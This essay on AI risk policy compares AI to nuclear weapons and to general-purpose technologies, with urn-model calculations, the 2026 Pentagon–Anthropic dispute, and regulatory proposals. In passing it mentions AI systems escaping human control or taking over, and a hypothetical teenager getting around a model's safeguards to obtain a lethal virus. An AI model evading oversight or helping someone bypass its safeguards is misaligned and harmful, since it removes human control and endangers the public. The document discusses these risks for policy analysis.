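### A factory that makes everything

American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Thompson (2026) asks Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark why private companies should build AI for profit if it is as dangerous as Anthropic's nuclear comparisons suggest. Clark replies that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time. Thompson takes this to mean that the nuclear comparison holds only for the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons, and not for the parts that make office workers a little more productive.

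Describing AI as a general-purpose technology with some weapon-like capabilities is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling it, but it is also a reasonable description. It works best where the dangerous capabilities are easy to separate from the useful ones. Anthropic worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, to test AI models' knowledge of nuclear technology and avoid spreading dangerous information. Hardly any customers need help with a warhead, so withholding that help has little downside. Biology is harder, because a capability that is too dangerous to release to everyone could still greatly speed up research.

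Some dangerous uses of AI are almost impossible to distinguish from harmless ones. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who wants to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The attacker can ask an AI model to scan the employees' public profiles and write each of them a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, but it also shows that the weapon-like parts of AI may not be separable from the rest.

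Makrehchi also places AI in both classes, and suggests asking how far along it is on each path. Five proposed tests check whether AI has broken with the pattern of earlier technologies, including whether its performance still follows simple trends and whether labor markets and laws can adapt within years. These tests would help detect a sudden break, but a dangerous ability could arrive on trend while the economy was adapting well. To estimate the tail risk, we also need some idea of how many weapon-like abilities a broad technology is likely to produce.

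### Balls from an urn

The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent anything. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

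Nuclear weapons were a gray ball mainly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, about 8,000 people would do so today, and governments could not keep such common materials from them.

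A technology in both classes could be worse than anything in only one of them, because it would combine the destructive power of a nuclear weapon with the wide availability of a general-purpose technology. A risk estimate based on the record of nuclear weapons, which only nine governments have, could be much too low for a weapon that spreads as easily as software.

Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball. If he is right and people keep inventing, they will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and international cooperation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

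In the simplest version of the model, each ball is a separate invention. Bostrom suggests a more realistic version in which strings connect some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. A general-purpose technology would be a ball tied to many others.

Suppose AI brings *k* new capabilities, and each has a probability *q* of being weapon-like. A weapon-like capability then has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe within 25 years. The chance that any one capability causes a catastrophe is *qr*, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *qr*. If the capabilities are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

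P = 1 − (1 − *qr*)^*k*

| New capabilities (*k*) | Chance that each is weapon-like (*q*) | Chance that a weapon-like one causes a catastrophe (*r*) | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 5% | 1% | 1.0% |

With 20 capabilities, the result is 9.5%, close to the 10% assumed for a single weapon. This is because each capability has a 5% chance of being weapon-like, so on average one of the 20 is, though there is a 36% chance that none are. In the average case, the other 19 would be harmless, and most people who used this technology would never see anything resembling a weapon.

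Learning that AI has many uses therefore lowers the risk in a mixture estimate, because it shifts weight toward the general-purpose class, but raises it in the urn formula, because more uses mean more draws. The common objection that AI isn't a weapon because it does so many things could support either a lower or a higher estimate, depending on whether the additional uses are more like better spreadsheets or more like advice on growing viruses.

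Nobody has measured any of the three inputs, and *k* depends on how a forecaster divides up what AI can do. Someone who splits biology into ten skills gets ten draws instead of one, and has to lower *q* or *r* to compensate. When the risk is small, the result is close to *k* × *q* × *r*, so a tenfold error in any one input changes the result about tenfold. The formula is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for producing a number to act on.

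### When one draw affects the next

Independence is a poor assumption, because the same underlying fact could make many capabilities dangerous at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all 20 are weapon-like and a 95% chance that none is. Each still has a 5% chance of being weapon-like, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 4.4%. All of that risk comes from the scenario in which all 20 are weapon-like, where the chance of a catastrophe is 88%.

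Capabilities can also make each other more dangerous. An AI system that can design a pathogen is a bigger threat if it can also break into a laboratory supplier's ordering system. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that neither capability would cause alone, the estimate would rise from 9.5% to about 11.2%.

Defenses matter more than either of these effects. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a technology's danger depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws. A virus that would devastate one population might do little harm to another whose immune systems recognize it. In the urn model, drawing a white ball can therefore make the gray and black ones less dangerous.

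Suppose the chance that a weapon-like capability causes a catastrophe starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value with each invention. The total risk is then about 4.3% after twenty inventions and would reach only about 4.9% over an endless series. If the chance stayed at 10%, an endless series would make a catastrophe practically certain. If defenders fell behind and the chance rose by a tenth of its value with each invention, the total risk after twenty would be about 25%. Over a long series of inventions, the trend in defenses matters more than the danger of the first few.

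AI can provide some of these defenses itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google has added language models to its fuzzers, and that AI can improve the systems that screen for dangerous genetic sequences. Bostrom would like protective technologies to arrive before the destructive ones they guard against, or at least soon after. But for some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, no adequate protection may exist. Nielsen argues that markets provide too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it.

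Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, so devastating civilization might take thousands of attackers or only one. Halving the number of potential attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

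### Many small harms

A general-purpose technology could also cause a catastrophe without producing a weapon. Bostrom describes a type of vulnerability in which huge numbers of people each do something slightly damaging because it benefits them, as when they burn fossil fuels. No one has to act out of malice, and stopping any one person would make almost no difference.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) develops a similar idea for AI. A *decisive* risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This distinction doesn't match the division between nuclear weapons and general-purpose technologies, because Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk both to climate change and to the buildup of nuclear arsenals,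 in which each additional warhead made war slightly more dangerous.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could perhaps cope with any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust the authorities riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

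Small harms could raise the tail risk by weakening institutions. Suppose a severe shock, such as a continent-wide blackout, has a 2% chance of happening each year. If 1 shock in 100 leads to collapse, the chance of collapse within 25 years is about 0.5%. If weaker institutions raise that share to 1 in 10, the chance rises to 4.9%, even though shocks are no more common. Someone who had counted only deaths from AI up to that point might have seen nothing alarming.

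In Kasirzadeh's scenario, unemployment, distrust and insecure networks make each other worse, so their combined effect can be far larger than a forecaster would expect from looking at each one separately. This would undermine the main reason for expecting AI to have a thin tail, which is that its failures would stay separate, as car crashes do.

Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which started in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly but weaker evidence that they cause irreversible collapse, since most economies were growing again within two years.

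*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. The societies in them face disaster without any serious opposition, whereas real people organize, resist and change course. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries, but the scenario does include little about who might stop the decline. Jedlička doesn't conclude that opposition would make AI safe, because conflict over AI could itself disrupt society before the most advanced systems arrive, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

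Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It brought overcrowded cities and brutal working conditions, and gave rise to socialism. They expect most of the harm from AI to come from people and companies pursuing their own interests, and doubt it would be existential.

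Their doubt is reasonable, since nobody has shown how distrust and unemployment would do permanent damage to the whole world. But it doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, because a collapse that killed a tenth of humanity through war and hunger would count as one even if the survivors rebuilt everything within fifty years.

### Two predictions about fission

Nuclear fission is a useful historical check because people expected it to provide both a terrible weapon and a wonderful source of power. The economist Tybout (1957) told a committee of the US Congress in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning* that the two uses relied on the same fuels and basic science. It would therefore have been a mistake to insist on classifying fission as either a weapon or an energy technology.

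The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was so worried about a bomb that he urged colleagues not to publish their work. He was right about the weapon and about how hard it would be to keep the science secret. The United States had atomic bombs less than seven years after the discovery of fission, the Soviet Union tested one four years later, and the world had about 70,000 warheads by 1986. Anyone who expected these weapons to destroy civilization within a few decades has so far been wrong. In the urn formula's terms, fission produced a weapon-like capability, but we still don't know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

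The best-known prediction about nuclear power came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 he told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, some defenders later claimed that he had meant fusion, but his papers contain no evidence of this. The electricity industry was skeptical at the time. The head of a Cleveland utility called the idea "a myth", because even free fuel would have removed only a small part of a customer's bill.

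Strauss was right that fission would supply electricity on a large scale, but wrong about the price. Reactors did not contribute significantly to the world's electricity until the 1970s and 1980s. They generated a record amount in 2025, but only 9% of the total, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

Nuclear weapons therefore arrived decades before nuclear power had much economic effect. This was partly because of government priorities. Tybout explains that the United States postponed its hopes for civilian uses in order to build weapons. A forecaster in 1950 who concluded from reactors' small electricity output that fission was developing slowly would have missed the danger. This is only one case, and a country at war put its resources into the bomb. But it supports the view that a technology's slow spread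 through the economy is poor evidence of how fast its weapon-like uses will develop.

Fission is a limited guide to what happens when a broad technology produces many new capabilities. It never became nearly as widespread as electricity or computing, and few lists of general-purpose technologies include it. Governments also took control of fission within a few years of its discovery, whereas private companies lead the development of AI.

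Neither class contains a technology that pursues its own goals, so any estimate based on the two leaves out the danger that AI itself might act against people. A forecaster has to estimate that danger from other evidence and add it. Narayanan and Kapoor would add very little, because they regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control and reject treating it as a separate species. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control could add more than the risk from both classes combined.

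## What policy follows from each class?

In early 2026 the American government fell out with Anthropic, and commentators used the company's nuclear comparison against it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in March, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The label, normally reserved for firms controlled by foreign adversaries, bars defense contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

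Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Anthropic petitioned against that decision in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

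### Turning the comparison around

Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the comparison literally. He argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy that company (quoted in Gruber 2026). He thought that unless Anthropic left decisions about military use to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

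Thompson has a point about consistency. The case for keeping chips from China depends on AI affecting the balance of power between countries, and a government that believes it does has reason to care who controls AI at home. But he also says that current models don't yet rival the military, so his argument applies mostly to future ones. A government's incentive to control AI also doesn't by itself justify doing so. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he called the argument descriptive and declined to endorse the Pentagon's conduct.

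The government also had the milder option of canceling the contract and buying from someone else. It did switch to OpenAI, but it also punished Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. A general could have the same fear about a supplier of engines or radios, so this argument doesn't depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon.

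In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on Noahpinion, the blogger Noah Smith accepts Thompson's argument and extends it to the public's use of AI. Americans can own a gun, he notes, but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. He expects AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to become more dangerous than tanks. In his example, an angry teenager gets around a model's safeguards and has it obtain a lethal virus from a laboratory. Smith asks why almost anyone may use such a tool without a license.

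He gives two reasons why AI agents are not regulated like guns. Controlling them that tightly would cost the economy too much, which is also why people are allowed to own cars, and nobody has yet used an agent for mass killing. The comparison with cars helps explain the lack of regulation but is weaker as a justification for it. A driver can kill dozens of people by steering into a crowd, but not millions, so a society can wait for such attacks and punish them. Waiting for the first engineered pandemic is more dangerous because that pandemic may itself be the catastrophe. Tanks are also a poor guide to AI policy. Hardly any civilian needs a tank, so banning them takes almost nothing from the public, whereas banning AI agents would take a useful tool away from millions of people.

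In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the nuclear comparison and compares AI to industrialization. He argues that, by Thompson's logic, governments during the Industrial Revolution could have seized any factory and destroyed any business that refused to comply. Industrialization led to aerial bombardment, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb, but Patel argues that free societies responded by banning or regulating those uses, not by taking control of all industry. He would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks.

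Patel would also pass laws against abuse by governments. America has about 100 million security cameras, and he calculates that having an AI model process one frame from each every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects that price to fall tenfold every year. A law could forbid this kind of surveillance without limiting other uses of the model.

Banning destructive uses is sensible but adds little, because cyberattacks and mass murder are already crimes. Punishment is a weak deterrent for attackers who expect to die or stay hidden, and no deterrent for an AI system that has escaped. In Patel's own precedents, governments also went further than banning uses. They control uranium and the ingredients of nerve agents to stop people from making weapons from them.

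Patel's other reply to Thompson is stronger. Anthropic had about half a dozen competitors, and the Pentagon could sign a voluntary contract with any of them. He concedes that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, that organization shouldn't be a private company. So his disagreement with Thompson is largely about how many companies will have the most powerful AI. If there are many, the government has less reason to take over any one of them, but will find it harder to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

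### Where to put the barrier

Nonproliferation policies for AI act at different stages of development. Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips. Limits on release, such as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview, keep a finished model from some or all of the public. Licensing would require developers to get government permission before releasing a model, and perhaps before training one.

Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. They think chip controls can delay a country's competitors but can't stop the technology from spreading. Finished models are even harder to contain. In June 2026, foreign nationals inside and outside the United States lost access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and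 Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

Resilience policies are meant to limit the damage from dangerous abilities, on the assumption that those abilities will spread. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the response to worms, the self-spreading programs that did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend similar protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which can't afford the defenses that technology companies have.

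For biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defenses. In Smith's example, the teenager's plan would fail if the laboratory checked what it was making and for whom. These measures help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

Screening DNA orders also limits who can obtain something dangerous, so it resembles nonproliferation more than the label "resilience" suggests. A limit on AI models affects everyone who uses them, most of whom have no interest in viruses, while a check on DNA orders affects only people who order DNA. A barrier at a later step burdens fewer people and is probably more reliable when that step is hard to avoid and easy to watch. Biology has more such steps than hacking, because a hacker may need only a computer and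 a target.

Resilience has a political weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit. It depends on many agencies, companies and local institutions doing their part, and the American government is not known for coordinating such work well. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. But a policy that relies on a single barrier can fail all at once, for example if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, and the damage will be worse if nobody has prepared.

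### Does a few months' delay help?

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) argues that many disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts that its economic effects have been normal so far, but notes that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. He takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon build better AI systems. Anthropic's Jack Clark gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2028. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson's conclusion implies support for extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

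They reply by defining what makes an intervention extraordinary. It acts on harms that people expect but haven't yet seen. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool rather than the criminal who misuses it. And it bypasses normal government process, for example through an emergency declaration. An extraordinary intervention doesn't need all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

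By this standard, voluntary tests before a model's release are fairly ordinary, and chip controls are modest. Licensing and limits on openly available models are much more extraordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a worrying example of government control over AI. The case fits their description well, since Hegseth acted alone, out of fear about the future, against a company that had made a tool.

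The case against acting before any harm has occurred depends partly on the reference class. Cities could wait for electrical fires before writing wiring codes because each fire burned a limited area and people learned from it, but nobody would propose waiting for a nuclear war before controlling plutonium. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for precaution when the justification is strong enough, but someone who thinks AI is like a weapon will find it strong enough much sooner than they do.

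Their main practical argument is that restricting a model would gain a few months at most before openly available models caught up. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open models and paid access to private ones, and perhaps control what researchers publish. Each new generation of models would create pressure for further limits.

A few months can still matter a lot to defenders, and Kapoor and Narayanan grant that early testing could give them time to prepare. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers can use the model as soon as it is public. A four-month head start cuts the hospitals' exposure from six months to two. If they need ten years, the same head start cuts their exposure by only about 3%. The delay therefore helps quick defenders most, so spending on resilience makes restriction more useful.

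A head start can also remain useful without growing. If defenders get every new model four months before the public, they keep the same lead each time, even though every model eventually spreads. This requires the companies with the best models to cooperate, and it stops working if an openly available model becomes the best.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government can restrict a general-purpose technology as if it were a weapon, or let a weapon spread as if it were electricity.

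The American government made the first mistake with encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. It limited exports of encryption software, proposed that every encryption product let the authorities decrypt messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later executive branch decisions rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Restricting AI could also delay medical treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

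Patel adds that a regulator with power over "catastrophic risk" or "threats to national security" could abuse it by deciding that a model is dangerous because it criticizes the president's tariffs or refuses to help with surveillance.

The second mistake is harder to undo, because a government can repeal a bad restriction but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to lean toward restriction when the two mistakes seem about equally likely and equally harmful. It isn't decisive, because repeal doesn't bring back people who died waiting for a treatment, and governments don't always give up powers once they have them.

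A worked example shows how the choice depends on the weight given to the weapon class. The numbers are invented. Suppose that restricting AI costs 1 unit, and that a catastrophe costs 100 units. If AI is weapon-like, restriction cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, say from 10% to 5%. If AI is a general-purpose technology, restriction does nothing for safety. When the weight on the weapon class is *w*, the expected benefit is *w* × 0.05 × 100, or 5*w* units. This is more than the cost of 1 unit when *w* is above 20%. In general, restriction pays when

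*w* > cost of restriction / (cut in risk × cost of catastrophe)

| | Cost of restriction | Cut in risk if AI is weapon-like | Cost of catastrophe | Restriction pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 5 points | 100 | 20% |
| More burdensome restriction | 3 | 5 points | 100 | 60% |
| Restriction of a few dangerous abilities | 0.1 | 5 points | 100 | 2% |
| Restriction that is easy to evade | 1 | 1 point | 100 | Never |
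| Worse catastrophe | 1 | 5 points | 800 | 2.5% |

The last row is arguably more realistic than the first. If a unit is $1 trillion, a catastrophe in the starting case is a $100 trillion loss, but 800 million deaths valued at only $1 million each come to $800 trillion.

Under the illustrative figures for the two classes, the forecast from the 2022 tournament's superforecasters is equivalent to putting a weight of about 6% on the weapon class, and the forecast from its experts is equivalent to about 40%. In the starting case, the experts should support restriction and the superforecasters should oppose it. If a catastrophe means a loss of 800 units, both groups should support restriction, even though their forecasts still differ as much as before.

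The threshold is just as sensitive to what restriction achieves. Suppose restriction only delays the danger by four months and defenders do nothing with the time. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over 25 years, the delay avoids about 0.13 percentage points of it. Even if a catastrophe means a loss of 800 units, restriction that means a loss of 1 unit is then worthwhile only if the weight is above 94%. But a short delay should involve a much smaller loss than a lasting restriction, and if that loss is a tenth of a unit, the threshold falls to about 9%. So two people who agree on the reference class could still reach opposite conclusions about restriction if only one expects defenders to use the delay.

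Restriction can also do harm that the simple formula leaves out. If restriction made governments complacent about resilience, and this raised the risk by half a point whichever class is right, the threshold in the starting case would rise from 20% to 30%.

### Measures that suit both classes

Some measures have so few drawbacks that they are worthwhile almost regardless of how much weight each reference class gets. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that already have support from both people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these measures.

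In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because it was too early to know what form the risks would take. Under this approach, developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and lawmakers use this information to write more precise rules later.

Incident reports are useful to both camps for different reasons. People who compare AI to electricity want them to help find and fix common faults, much as fire departments record the causes of fires. People who compare it to nuclear weapons want a record of near misses, since these may be the only warning before a disaster. Reports could also help forecasters revise how much weight they give each class. A long series of small, unrelated failures would favor the general-purpose class, while failures that spread from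 one system to thousands would favor the weapon class. The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a measure with precedents in the Cold War.

Disclosure has limits, because a company can report a danger accurately and release the model anyway. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules as well.

### The proposals of late 2026

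Amodei would model those rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He considers cars, airplanes and drugs the best comparisons for AI at its current stage, because all are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants outside testing and auditing of the most advanced models, and a power to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

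Amodei, the executive best known for a nuclear comparison, bases his domestic policy on cars and airplanes, which are both on Lipsey's list of general-purpose technologies. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear comparison, also recommend learning from aviation and drug regulators. This agreement is partly superficial, since they emphasize standards and existing institutions, whereas Amodei wants a power to stop releases. But aviation shows that a general-purpose technology can be subject to strict safety checks before use, as new airliners are.

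In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he wants to keep chip controls on China. The chip controls follow from classing AI as a weapon, and the testing rules from classing it as a dangerous product. The speed limits have no precedent in either class because they address AI's potential to design its successors, which neither electricity nor nuclear weapons could do.

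Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this plan voluntarily. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Two weeks is enough time to run tests and look for obvious problems, but not for hospitals or power companies to change their defenses.

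On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how much smarter than people their systems may become. Companies would need safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

Altman and Brockman's proposed cap on AI capability is closer to nuclear arms control than anything in Amodei's aviation model, because it limits the capability itself, whatever people want to use it for. But its purpose is to keep people in control of AI, so it applies a method from the weapon class to a danger that nuclear weapons don't pose.

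The method also needs a way to check compliance. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that people in AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programs aren't diverting material to weapons. Under arms control treaties, countries check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes from a distance. Inspecting how data centers use their chips would resemble the agency's work, while a limit on the intelligence of AI systems in both America and China would need treaty-style verification. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expect the same for AI.

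In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and suggested an agency like the one that inspects nuclear materials, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*. But in *Governance of superintelligence* they also wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. A complete stop is a simpler rule than a ceiling that rises over time. The ceiling restricts companies less, so they have less reason to cheat, but inspectors would still have to find anyone who exceeded it.

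In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Legislation would partly answer this objection, provided that the companies don't write it, but an agreement among the companies would not, because those that set the limit would profit from raising it.
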